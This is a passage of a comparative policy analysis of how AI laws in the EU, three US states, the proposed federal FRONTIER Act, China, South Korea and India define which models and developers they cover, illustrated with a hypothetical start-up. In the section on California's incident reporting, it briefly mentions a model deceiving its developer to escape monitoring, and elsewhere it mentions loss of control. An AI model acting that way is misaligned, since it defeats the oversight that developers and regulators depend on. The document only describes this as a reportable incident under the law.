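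There seems to be no public record of a fine for failure to notify. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicts that corrective orders will outnumber major fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a business more than a fine.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq, which describes two sets of requests. One covered the safety and security of models, independent evaluations, and monitoring after release, and went to companies including developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار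 الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, and had not named them. But Arab48 connects that number with safety measures, while Mondaq connects it with training data.

Lawyers also differ on the details. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the requests to 24 August and reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq calls them legally binding. It says that companies may ignore a kind of "simple" request about AI systems, but that the Commission can fine them for not answering requests about general-purpose models. The title alone is therefore weak evidence that replies were optional.

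These requests apparently did not cover whether companies had classified their models correctly. They may still help the AI Office find missed notifications, because a developer that has published no training summary and avoided informal contact could plausibly have missed a notification too. Engineers and contractors can also report a developer anonymously through the AI Office's whistleblower tool, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer. The general complaints tool is open to everyone but does not cover the obligations on general-purpose models, as Help Net Security explains.

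The AI Office has few people to follow up such leads. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had proposed another 38 posts, subject to the 2027 EU budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that about 35 people worked on enforcement and that they should concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models. By October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

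Because developers notify the regulator, this small staff doesn't have to make the first estimate of a model's training compute, but checking developers' figures is harder. An official who doubts Larkspur's estimate has to examine chip records or training logs. Officials considering a designation have to study the model itself, possibly without the developer's help.

### Does 10^25 catch too many models?

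The threshold is meant to identify the most advanced models. In the March 2025 version of its questions and answers, the Commission noted that only a handful of companies developed models with systemic risk, and that a training run at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros. Larkspur could exceed the threshold several times over in less than eight weeks with 16,000 chips. As the leading developers use more compute, a growing share of the models above the threshold will be far from the frontier, and their developers will have the full set of systemic-risk duties for each one.

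The rebuttal procedure isn't a good remedy for an outdated threshold. It is meant for exceptions, and it puts the burden on the developer. If dozens of developers used it to make the same argument, the AI Office would have to answer them one at a time.

The better remedy is Article 51(3), which requires the Commission to change the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and also lets it add benchmarks. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have at least three months to object. The process is slow compared with AI development but much faster than amending the Act. The threshold was still 10^25 in the text in force in July 2026.

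The Act's relative definition supports raising the threshold as the frontier moves, but there is a reasonable case for leaving it in place. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous after a rival releases a better one. Better training methods strengthen this case, because developers can now get more capability from 10^25 operations than they could when the EU chose the figure. However, the Commission thinks society may also adapt to a given level of capability, which would make some older models less worrying.

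A higher threshold would also leave the AI Office to find and designate any dangerous models between the old threshold and the new one, because their developers would stop sending notices. The office has a few dozen people on enforcement, so it would probably miss some. Heim and Koessler's two-stage approach, which uses compute only as a first filter, would avoid much of this problem. However, the Commission probably can't adopt it by delegated act, because under Articles 51 and 52 the same condition triggers both the notice and the duties.

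## US state laws and bills in Congress: developers apply the definition to themselves

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier-model law that relies on developers to classify themselves. As in the EU, each law automatically covers any model above a compute threshold, but these states don't require developers to report that a model will exceed it. Each developer must recognize for itself when it has started a training run large enough to trigger its first duties.

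### Nearly the same definition in three states

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and the other two laws borrow heavily from it. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law applies only to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained such a model, or has started training one and intends to use that much compute. More of the law applies to "large frontier developers", which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

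New York adopted the same definition as California after amending the first version of its law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but complained in a memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that she had already agreed changes with the legislature, which she signed in March 2026. The New York State Senate's final *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. It applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

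Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the act's main obligations closely track those in the other two states' laws and that it has the same compute threshold. Another firm's note, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states.

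The statutes give developers less help with the calculation than the European Commission's guidelines do. SB 53 and the RAISE Act count the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". They don't mention synthetic data, and they allow no margin of error. Suppose a developer uses 9.7 × 10^25 operations for training and another 5 × 10^24 to generate private training data. The Commission would count both, for a total of 1.02 × 10^26, which is just over California's threshold of 10^26. In California the developer has to decide for itself whether generating data is part of the training run, and it could reasonably decide either way.

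The definitions are also unclear when one company builds on another's model. Suppose Tansy, the imaginary company that adapts other developers' models, takes one trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and adds 10^25 of its own. The result is a frontier model because the definition includes the original run. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the compute that "the person has used", and Tansy has used only a tenth of the threshold. On that reading, the frontier model has no frontier developer, and nobody has any duties. A court might well attribute the original run to Tansy instead. Neither statute has a procedure for asking an official in advance which reading applies.

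### What developers publish and what the state receives

Developers publish most of the documents these laws require on their own websites. A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading human control. The developer must follow its framework and review it every year.

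Every frontier developer, large or not, must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The basic report gives the release date, the languages, the intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the company, most of which a product page would also include. Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds the framework and transparency report requirements identical in California and New York.

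California itself receives two kinds of document from developers. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and large ones must also send it summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The definition of an incident is narrow, so a developer could be covered for years without having one to report. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury, although a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count even if no one is hurt.

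New York also requires large frontier developers to register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a current disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and paid their share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes. The office publishes a list of companies that have filed.

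This is the closest New York comes to notification, but the notice is about the company rather than its models. The statute requires the notice to include a contact at the company, but not the names of its models, their training compute or their abilities. The office can ask for more information, and would have to do so to find out what the company is training.

Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describes a similar filing requirement in Illinois, which is also the first state to require independent audits. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law begins to take effect. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* explains that auditors check whether a company complies with its safety framework, and the full reports go to the state's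 emergency management agency and attorney general. An auditor with access to training records might notice that a company had miscounted its compute, but only companies that have already classified themselves as large frontier developers will hire one.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
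| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration of large developers | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Separate maximum for later violations |
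| Penalty for not registering | None | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |

Law firms disagree about when incident reporting begins in Illinois. Shumaker gives 2028, but Wilson Sonsini and Davis Wright Tremaine list only the framework and audit duties as starting that late. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes different penalties for first and later violations, as in New York's law.

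### A start-up above one threshold and below the other

Larkspur's planned model of 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which the EU would cover, is outside all three state laws. If Larkspur instead builds the larger model of 2 × 10^26 operations, starting in August 2027 and releasing it in February 2028, it becomes a frontier developer. It does not become a large one, because its turnover of €300 million is below $500 million.

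On the day training starts, Larkspur has nothing to send to any of the three states. Its duties after that are modest.

- **California:** Larkspur publishes the basic transparency report when it releases the model, and reports any critical safety incident within 15 days. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It also may not retaliate against the employees who manage the risk of such incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law, and it has to tell them about their rights.
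- **New York:** The same basic report is enough, but the deadline for incidents is 72 hours. Larkspur doesn't register.
- **Illinois:** Larkspur reports incidents within 72 hours and, on Shumaker's account, publishes a transparency report without the risk summaries that large developers add. It doesn't register, publish a framework or hire an auditor.

Larkspur may face few consequences if it ignores these duties. The penalty clauses in SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only where "a large frontier developer" fails to publish a document, fails to report an incident or makes a false statement. Larkspur is legally required to report an incident, but neither state's attorney general can collect the penalty if it doesn't. An employee in California could sue over retaliation, and prosecutors might be able to use a more general law. Otherwise, compliance by smaller frontier developers depends mostly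 on their willingness to obey.

In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislators explained the revenue test as a way of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Larkspur doesn't fit that description well, because it has just trained a model with twice the compute that the law uses to define a frontier model. The legislators partly acknowledged this problem, writing that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

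Larkspur could also become a large frontier developer overnight. If its 2027 revenue is $510 million, it qualifies from 1 January 2028. SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no grace period, so it would need a published framework in both states and a disclosure statement in New York on that day. A sale could have the same effect, because the revenue test includes affiliates. If a company with revenue of $2 billion took control of Larkspur, the buyer's revenue for the previous year would count too.

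### Who can change the definition

In California, only the legislature can change the thresholds. By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions to keep up with the technology, but the legislature can ignore its recommendations. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether someone other than the developer can verify the result. It must also align with a federal definition where that is consistent with the law's purposes.

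New York's office has more power over what developers must do than over who the law covers. It can make rules to implement the law and can consider additional reporting requirements. Because the statute sets the thresholds, a rule that lowered them would probably go beyond implementing it. From 2028 the office will publish an annual report that can recommend amendments. In Illinois, the emergency management agency will issue guidance and annual reports, according to the official summary on LegiScan, which mentions no power to change the thresholds.

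In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the bill as a stricter version of SB 53. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and modified versions of those models if the modification used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Developers would have applied these tests themselves, as they do under SB 53. But from 2027 a state agency would have set the compute thresholds by regulation, while the cost thresholds stayed in the statute.

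By contrast, SB 1047 would have covered Larkspur's larger model in full under its cost test, regardless of the company's revenue. At an assumed $2 an hour for each chip, running 100,000 chips for 47 days costs about $226 million.

In his veto message, Newsom criticised SB 1047 for regulating only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, also leaves out those smaller models, and it reserves most of its duties for companies with large revenues. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* traces the new approach to the state's expert report on frontier AI, which emphasised transparency. Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored both bills, wrote that emphasis into SB 53. Newsom's objection is stronger against a law that restricts what developers can do than against one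 that mainly makes them publish documents.

Leaving the thresholds to the legislature protects developers from sudden changes. A company planning a training run for next year can read the statute and know that no official will lower the threshold before the run ends. But the figures could become outdated, as could the EU's threshold. An agency could correct them within months, but it could also change them in response to lobbying or a new governor.

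### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal also relies on self-classification. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), numbered H.R. 9925. The text of 22 July 2026 defines a frontier model by the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations. (It actually prints the number as 10 times 26, which would cover any general-purpose model trained with more than 260 operations, but this is evidently a typesetting error.)

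The bill has three tiers:

- A **frontier developer** has trained a model above the threshold or started to. It must publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A **large frontier developer** has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. It must publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, and file an annual disclosure statement.
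- A **very large frontier developer** has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also retain a federally licensed organisation to assess its safety measures at least every six months.

The federal bill's spending test covers companies that the states' revenue test does not. If Larkspur has spent $1.2 billion on AI development in three years, it is a large frontier developer under the bill but a small one in California. The bill also gives developers 90 days to comply after they first qualify as large. Its civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day apply to every frontier developer. Developers in the smallest tier would therefore have a stronger reason to report incidents than they have under SB 53.

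Under the bill, each developer rather than an agency would determine its tier, by checking its own accounts as of the first day of every month. The bill gives officials no power to designate a company that falls below the thresholds, and it gives companies no way to ask for a ruling.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could revise the thresholds by regulation, but only upwards. This limit fits poorly with the bill's instruction to set thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the compute, that instruction would call for a lower threshold, which only Congress could enact. The limit does protect small companies from an ambitious regulator. Reviews every two years would cover only whether an increase was warranted,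 and any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication.

Officials would have more discretion in an emergency. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a named frontier model after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order could last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on a new finding. The developer could have a hearing and could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. This power resembles designation, except that the statute already limits which models the Secretary can name. The Secretary could not issue an order against a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, however alarming its behaviour, unless its developer had derived it from a model already under an order.

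The July text would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three state laws. The ban appears to reach existing duties too, because it covers enforcing laws as well as adopting them, though the word "new" leaves some room to argue otherwise. For incident reporting, the ban covers AI models of any size, so states could not require reports about models below 10^26 operations, and the federal law wouldn't require them either.

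At least one other bill would make testing a condition of release. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar developers from releasing a system trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. The bill sets the threshold, but the developer would still be the first to count its own operations. A miscount would matter more under this bill, because a developer that wrongly thought it was below the threshold would be releasing a system illegally.

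### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. It also reports that it is unclear what the new majority will do about these issues. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, and some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

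Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. The new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. None of the reported changes affects the coverage test.

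If the new version passed in that form, the federal law would set a minimum and states could go further. Illinois could probably keep its audits for companies that the federal bill didn't treat as large. States might like that, but the law wouldn't give companies the single set of rules that many of them would most want from it. This may explain why Obernolte has held back.

The bill's prospects are uncertain even with the new majorities. H.R. 9925 lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Under the Senate's usual rules it would need 60 votes, including at least four from Republicans, and neither majority reaches the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. A bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus of more than two dozen House members, formed in November, may help find those votes. Meanwhile, the state laws bind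 developers, and more states may pass similar ones. Democrats took full control of six more state governments, and Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress.

### The company that stays silent

Self-classification is easiest to defend for a company that intends to obey the law. Larkspur can work out whether California's law covers it from a compute estimate and last year's accounts, before it spends anything on training. It doesn't need an official's opinion, and a change of administration can't alter the answer. The state also spends almost nothing on deciding coverage, which matters for agencies like the Office of Emergency Services that weren't set up to study AI models.

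The procedure also gives companies good access to the courts. If California's attorney general believes a company is a large frontier developer and the company disagrees, the attorney general has to sue for the penalty. A judge would then decide, from evidence about chips, training time and revenue, whether the company met the statute's definition. Under designation, a company may have to comply first and challenge the decision afterwards. The advantage is smaller for a company that is unsure how to apply the definition, like the one with the synthetic data, because it may get an answer only by being sued.

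The objection is that nobody checks a company that doesn't declare itself covered. If a developer trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and publishes no documents, the state can't distinguish it from a developer that never reached the threshold. California has no register of covered developers. New York's list will show which large companies have filed, but a company could be missing because its revenue is too low, its model is too small, or it has broken the law.

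This matters less for the best-known developers. Their revenue is hard to hide, they advertise their models, and journalists and rivals would quickly notice if one had no safety framework. It matters more for a company that trains a large model for its own use, a foreign developer with few American staff, or a well-funded start-up with little revenue. The states' main penalties exclude only the start-up, but all three could go unnoticed for a long time.

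An employee might report the company, but SB 53's own whistleblower protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who added up the training compute or an accountant who knows the revenue may not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law still protects them. A company that has decided SB 53 doesn't apply to it may also have nobody whose job is to manage these safety risks.

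The penalties for failing to register are small as well. New York's is $1,000 a day, so a company that stayed off the state's register for a year would owe $365,000, less than a tenth of a percent of revenue for any company large enough to have to file. The state could also treat the missing statement as a failure to submit a required document, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. The FRONTIER Act's penalty of $10,000 a day would come to $3.65 million a year.

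States could reduce the problem by requiring every frontier developer to send a short notice when it starts a run above the threshold, as the EU does. The notice would take an honest company an hour or so, and the state would at least know about the smaller frontier developers, which currently have no reason to contact it until something goes wrong. To catch a dishonest company that ignored this duty too, the state would need information from someone else, such as the cloud provider that rents out the chips. None of the three state laws requires cloud providers to report large training runs.

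## China, South Korea and India: filing, confirmation and permission

In China, a chatbot offered to the public needs a filing number from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator. App stores have begun to check for this number, so a company can't easily avoid filing. In South Korea, companies classify their own systems but can ask a ministry for a ruling if they are unsure. India asked companies in March 2024 to get government permission for "under-tested" models, but dropped the request two weeks later.

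### A trigger based on public opinion

China bases oversight on the effect a service might have on public opinion, rather than on training compute or tested capability. Its interim measures on generative AI services took effect in August 2023. Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. An earlier draft would have required an assessment before a company offered any generative AI service to the public (Library of Congress, 2023).

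The phrase about public opinion comes from older rules on internet services, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) gives in English. The rules list forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos, live streams and mini-apps, along with any other service that offers a channel for expressing public opinion or could incite the public to "engage in specific activities". Most of the listed services let people reach one another, so a chatbot that talks to one person at a time isn't obviously among them. But a regulator worried about mobilisation would have reason to include a popular chatbot, because it can give millions of people the same account of a protest.

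In practice, the phrase seems to exclude few consumer products. The law firm Zhong Lun wrote in *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part III)* in 2023 that officials read it broadly, to cover virtually any product through which users exchange information. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a post by the pseudonymous Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, drew on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024 and similarly concluded that the strictest procedure generally applied to all public-facing generative AI, including typical chatbots and image generators. Some industry insiders said that officials had also included products meant only for business customers.

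The filing requirement does not depend on the model's size. Larkspur would have to file if it trained a tiny model with 10^22 operations and offered it as a free chatbot in Shanghai, but apparently not if it trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and used it only in its own laboratory.

The 2018 rules also let the city-level internet regulator or police require an individual company to carry out an assessment by notifying it in writing, which is close to designation. A sharp rise in users can also trigger the duty, as can the spread of unlawful content that existing safeguards failed to stop. Zhong Lun thought these rules might apply to generative AI services, but Article 17 refers only to "relevant state provisions" without specifying which ones.

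### From a form to a test

China's first filing duty for algorithms appeared to require only notice. The March 2022 regulations on recommendation algorithms, which choose what users see in a feed or a shop, gave companies ten working days after launch to file. The 2023 measures refer to the same filing procedure, so their text alone suggests that a chatbot's developer can launch first and file afterwards.

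During 2023 the CAC was already requiring developers of large models to submit assessment reports that normally ran to over a hundred pages, Zhong Lun reported, although the legal basis was unclear. By contrast, the ordinary assessment under the 2018 rules involved an online form and usually took less than a month.

By 2024 a separate procedure for large models had grown up alongside the old one. On Bit Wise's account, a public-facing service typically went through these steps:

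1. The company completed the ordinary algorithm filing, which was largely a formality.
2. It submitted a file on the model, with a security self-assessment, the service agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It created test accounts so that officials could try the model before release. Some lawyers said that the CAC had outsourced this testing.
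4. If the officials were not satisfied, the company adjusted the model and they tested it again, sometimes over several rounds.
5. Once the CAC accepted the filing, the service could go online and its name went on a public list.

Bit Wise's sources disagreed on some points, including whether the company or the regulator started the fuller procedure and whether provincial offices tested models themselves or only forwarded the documents. Companies that went through the process three months apart could also have different experiences.

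China's tests mainly concern the content of a model's output. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, a Chinese technical standard in ETO AGORA, tells providers to submit an assessment report with their filing and lists 29 types of safety risk in its definition of illegal and unhealthy information. The standard sets minimum requirements for the data used in red teaming and the level of risk acceptable for deployment, according to *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024). The state doesn't publish its testers' questions, but all the insiders Bit Wise spoke to expected content to be the priority. The 2023 measures require chatbots to reflect "core socialist values", so a model far too weak to draw scrutiny from the European Commission could still be delayed over its answers about politics.

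A company that builds on someone else's filed model goes through a lighter procedure called registration (*dengji*). *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) distinguishes this from filing (*beian*), because registration mainly keeps a record and involves no substantive approval beforehand. If Larkspur built a travel app that called Alibaba's Qwen model, it would have to register the app with the local internet regulator and show users the model's name and its filing or registration number.

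### When a filing works as a licence

Scholars disagree about how closely China's registration system resembles licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, quoted in Bit Wise, reported that lawyers had found many AI firms only had to register their assessments with local offices and did not need a licence. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators treated registration more like licensing, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security.

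Zhang's account fits the text of the measures better, while Sheehan's fits what the lawyers told Bit Wise. In the EU, Larkspur can go ahead without a reply to its notice, but in China it needs the regulator to accept its documents. If officials keep replying with questions, the product stays off the market even though nobody has refused it. Pi and colleagues, who studied the official documents, therefore describe the system as pre-market approval and say that failing to meet its requirements can prevent deployment.

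Apple received approval in July 2026 to offer its Apple Intelligence features on iPhones in China, but Shanghai's internet regulator didn't announce a registration for tablets and laptops until November, according to *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026). The iPhone approval evidently didn't cover those other devices.

One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail the process, because it can always adjust the model and try again. An open-ended process may be worse for a company than a refusal, because the company could answer or challenge the reasons in a written refusal but might have nothing to contest while a filing drags on. The government publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't tell how many companies are stuck or have given up.

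Acceptance seems to have become fairly routine. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives the latest official count: 1,245 filed services by 31 October 2026, including 133 added in September and October. Another 955 applications had completed the lighter registration. These are not totals of models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes.

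MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that the CAC had accepted 748 services by the end of 2025, which means it accepted about 50 a month over the preceding ten months. In February, officials in Beijing said they had cut the average filing time there to two months by giving companies individual guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

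Most applicants get approval in two months, which is a modest burden. But the approval is in effect a licence, because officials can hold back any service indefinitely, and the companies most likely to wait are those whose models produce content the government dislikes.

### Finding the services that did not file

In April 2026 the CAC announced a four-month, two-stage campaign against misuse of AI, with failure to file first on its list of problems for the first stage, according to HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息*. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) reports that by early July the authorities had taken action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products. That figure covers every kind of violation in the first stage, including missing labels on AI-generated content, so it doesn't show how many services had failed to file.

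Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* describes a similar campaign in 2025, in which Shanghai's internet regulator had 15 large platforms, including the video site Bilibili and the shopping site Pinduoduo, remove unfiled AI products and posts promoting them. It also finds that local penalties across China mostly concerned content safety or filing.

Companies that distribute apps also help the regulator. Huawei added a check on generative AI filings to its app store, Xinhua reports. In November 2026, Apple added a page where developers can submit declarations for generative AI apps in mainland China, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026).

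A trigger based on public availability is easy to check. Anyone with a phone can see whether a chatbot has been released, and a store can ask for its filing number without knowing how the developer trained the model. California, by contrast, can't see from outside whether a company has passed 10^26 operations. The Chinese approach would not help a government worried about a powerful model that a company has not released.

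Some local governments also pay companies to file. Shenzhen, for example, offers up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm, according to Pi and colleagues. A company there that isn't sure whether it has to file has a good reason to assume that it does.

### South Korea: a threshold and a question to the ministry

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. The law covers very large models and sensitive uses of AI, and defines each category separately.

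In South Korea, a system trained with a cumulative total of at least 10^26 operations counts as "high-performance AI" and is subject to safety duties, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The ministry chose the figure partly with American practice in mind. Larkspur's planned model of 3.6 × 10^25 operations would fall below this threshold, but its larger model of 2 × 10^26 would be covered.

A company can work this out for itself, but deciding whether a system is "high-impact AI" takes more judgement, because it depends on what the system does and how seriously it could affect people's rights. The ministry's guideline gives criteria and examples for fields that include energy, healthcare, nuclear power, criminal investigation, hiring, loan screening and transport, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Whatever the size of the model, the operator of a high-impact system must be able to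 explain its results, have a plan to protect users, provide for human supervision, and keep records of what it has done.

The business first assesses its own system. If it is unsure, it may ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm whether the system is high-impact, and the ministry can consult an expert committee. The ministry normally has 30 days to answer and can extend this once by another 30. This is a request for determination, like the one in the 2026 US order, but it concerns a use of AI, and the criteria are public.

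Suppose Larkspur sells Korean employers a tool that ranks job applicants. Hiring is on the list, so Larkspur can probably classify the tool without help. It might be less sure about a tool that only summarises applications for a human recruiter, since a bad summary could keep someone from getting an interview. If it asks the ministry on 1 March 2027, it can expect an answer by 31 March, or by 30 April if the ministry needs longer.

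The news site AlgeriaTech notes that the ministry doesn't publish a list of high-impact products, so providers must classify their own. A company that never asks the ministry is still responsible for its own reading of the law. The procedure therefore helps honest companies that are unsure, but does little to identify companies that are careless about classification.

Critics of the draft decree raised opposing objections. The trade association CCIA (2025) had serious concerns about how the ministry would decide which systems were high-impact and subject them to extra duties, and asked for more precise definitions. An article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argued instead that the government had delayed the law's consequences and narrowed its reach so far that its regulatory functions were largely symbolic. The ministry's answers to requests for confirmation could help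 settle this disagreement by showing how broadly it interprets its criteria, but only if it publishes them.

### India: two weeks of asking for permission

On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent online platforms an advisory on AI. Platforms were to offer "under-testing / unreliable" models to Indian users only with the "explicit permission of the Government of India", as quoted by LatestLY. They also had to warn users that the output might be wrong. The advisory followed a controversy over how Google's Gemini chatbot answered a journalist's question about the prime minister, and national elections were approaching, as the Internet Governance Project (2024) pointed out.

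On its face this was a licensing requirement with a very vague trigger. All language models make mistakes, so a cautious lawyer could have called any of them unreliable. A developer could hardly prove otherwise, since no amount of testing can show that a chatbot will never give a false answer.

Start-up founders complained immediately. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India", according to IPRMENTLAW. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory and stopped asking platforms to seek permission. Inc42 reported that the ministry also dropped a requirement to send the government a status report, but told platforms to comply with the rest of the advisory immediately. The law firm JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* attributes the change to ambiguities in the first text.

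It was never clear that the ministry could enforce the permission requirement. According to an analysis for IAPP, advisories are not binding under Indian law, although they indicate the government's thinking. Platforms still had reason to take this advisory seriously, because it concerned their duties under existing internet rules, which the same ministry oversees.

Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, sees the quick reversal as evidence that Indian policy is agile. That is partly fair, since a government should correct its mistakes quickly. But the ministry could issue the advisory so easily and withdraw it in two weeks because an advisory doesn't go through the process for making a binding rule. A company planning a launch in India that month had to guess whether it needed permission and whether the answer would still hold by the launch date.

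### Who bears the burden of doubt

When it is unclear whether a rule covers a product, someone has to do the work of finding out or face the consequences of guessing wrong. Suppose Larkspur offers companies a writing assistant that their employees use to draft letters, press releases and job advertisements.

In China, Larkspur could argue that the assistant isn't a public-facing service. But officials have sometimes included business products, and if they disagreed, they could treat the assistant as unfiled and have it removed. Filing unnecessarily might take a couple of months and some paperwork. Most companies would probably file, so they bear almost all the burden of the uncertainty, and the regulator can leave the phrase vague without losing many filings.

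South Korea divides the burden more evenly between companies and the state. Larkspur would first have to decide whether drafting job advertisements counts as hiring, but it could ask the ministry and expect an answer within 60 days. The state then has to employ people who can answer, and each vague criterion in the decree creates more work for them. This gives the ministry a reason, which the CAC mostly lacks, to write clearer criteria.

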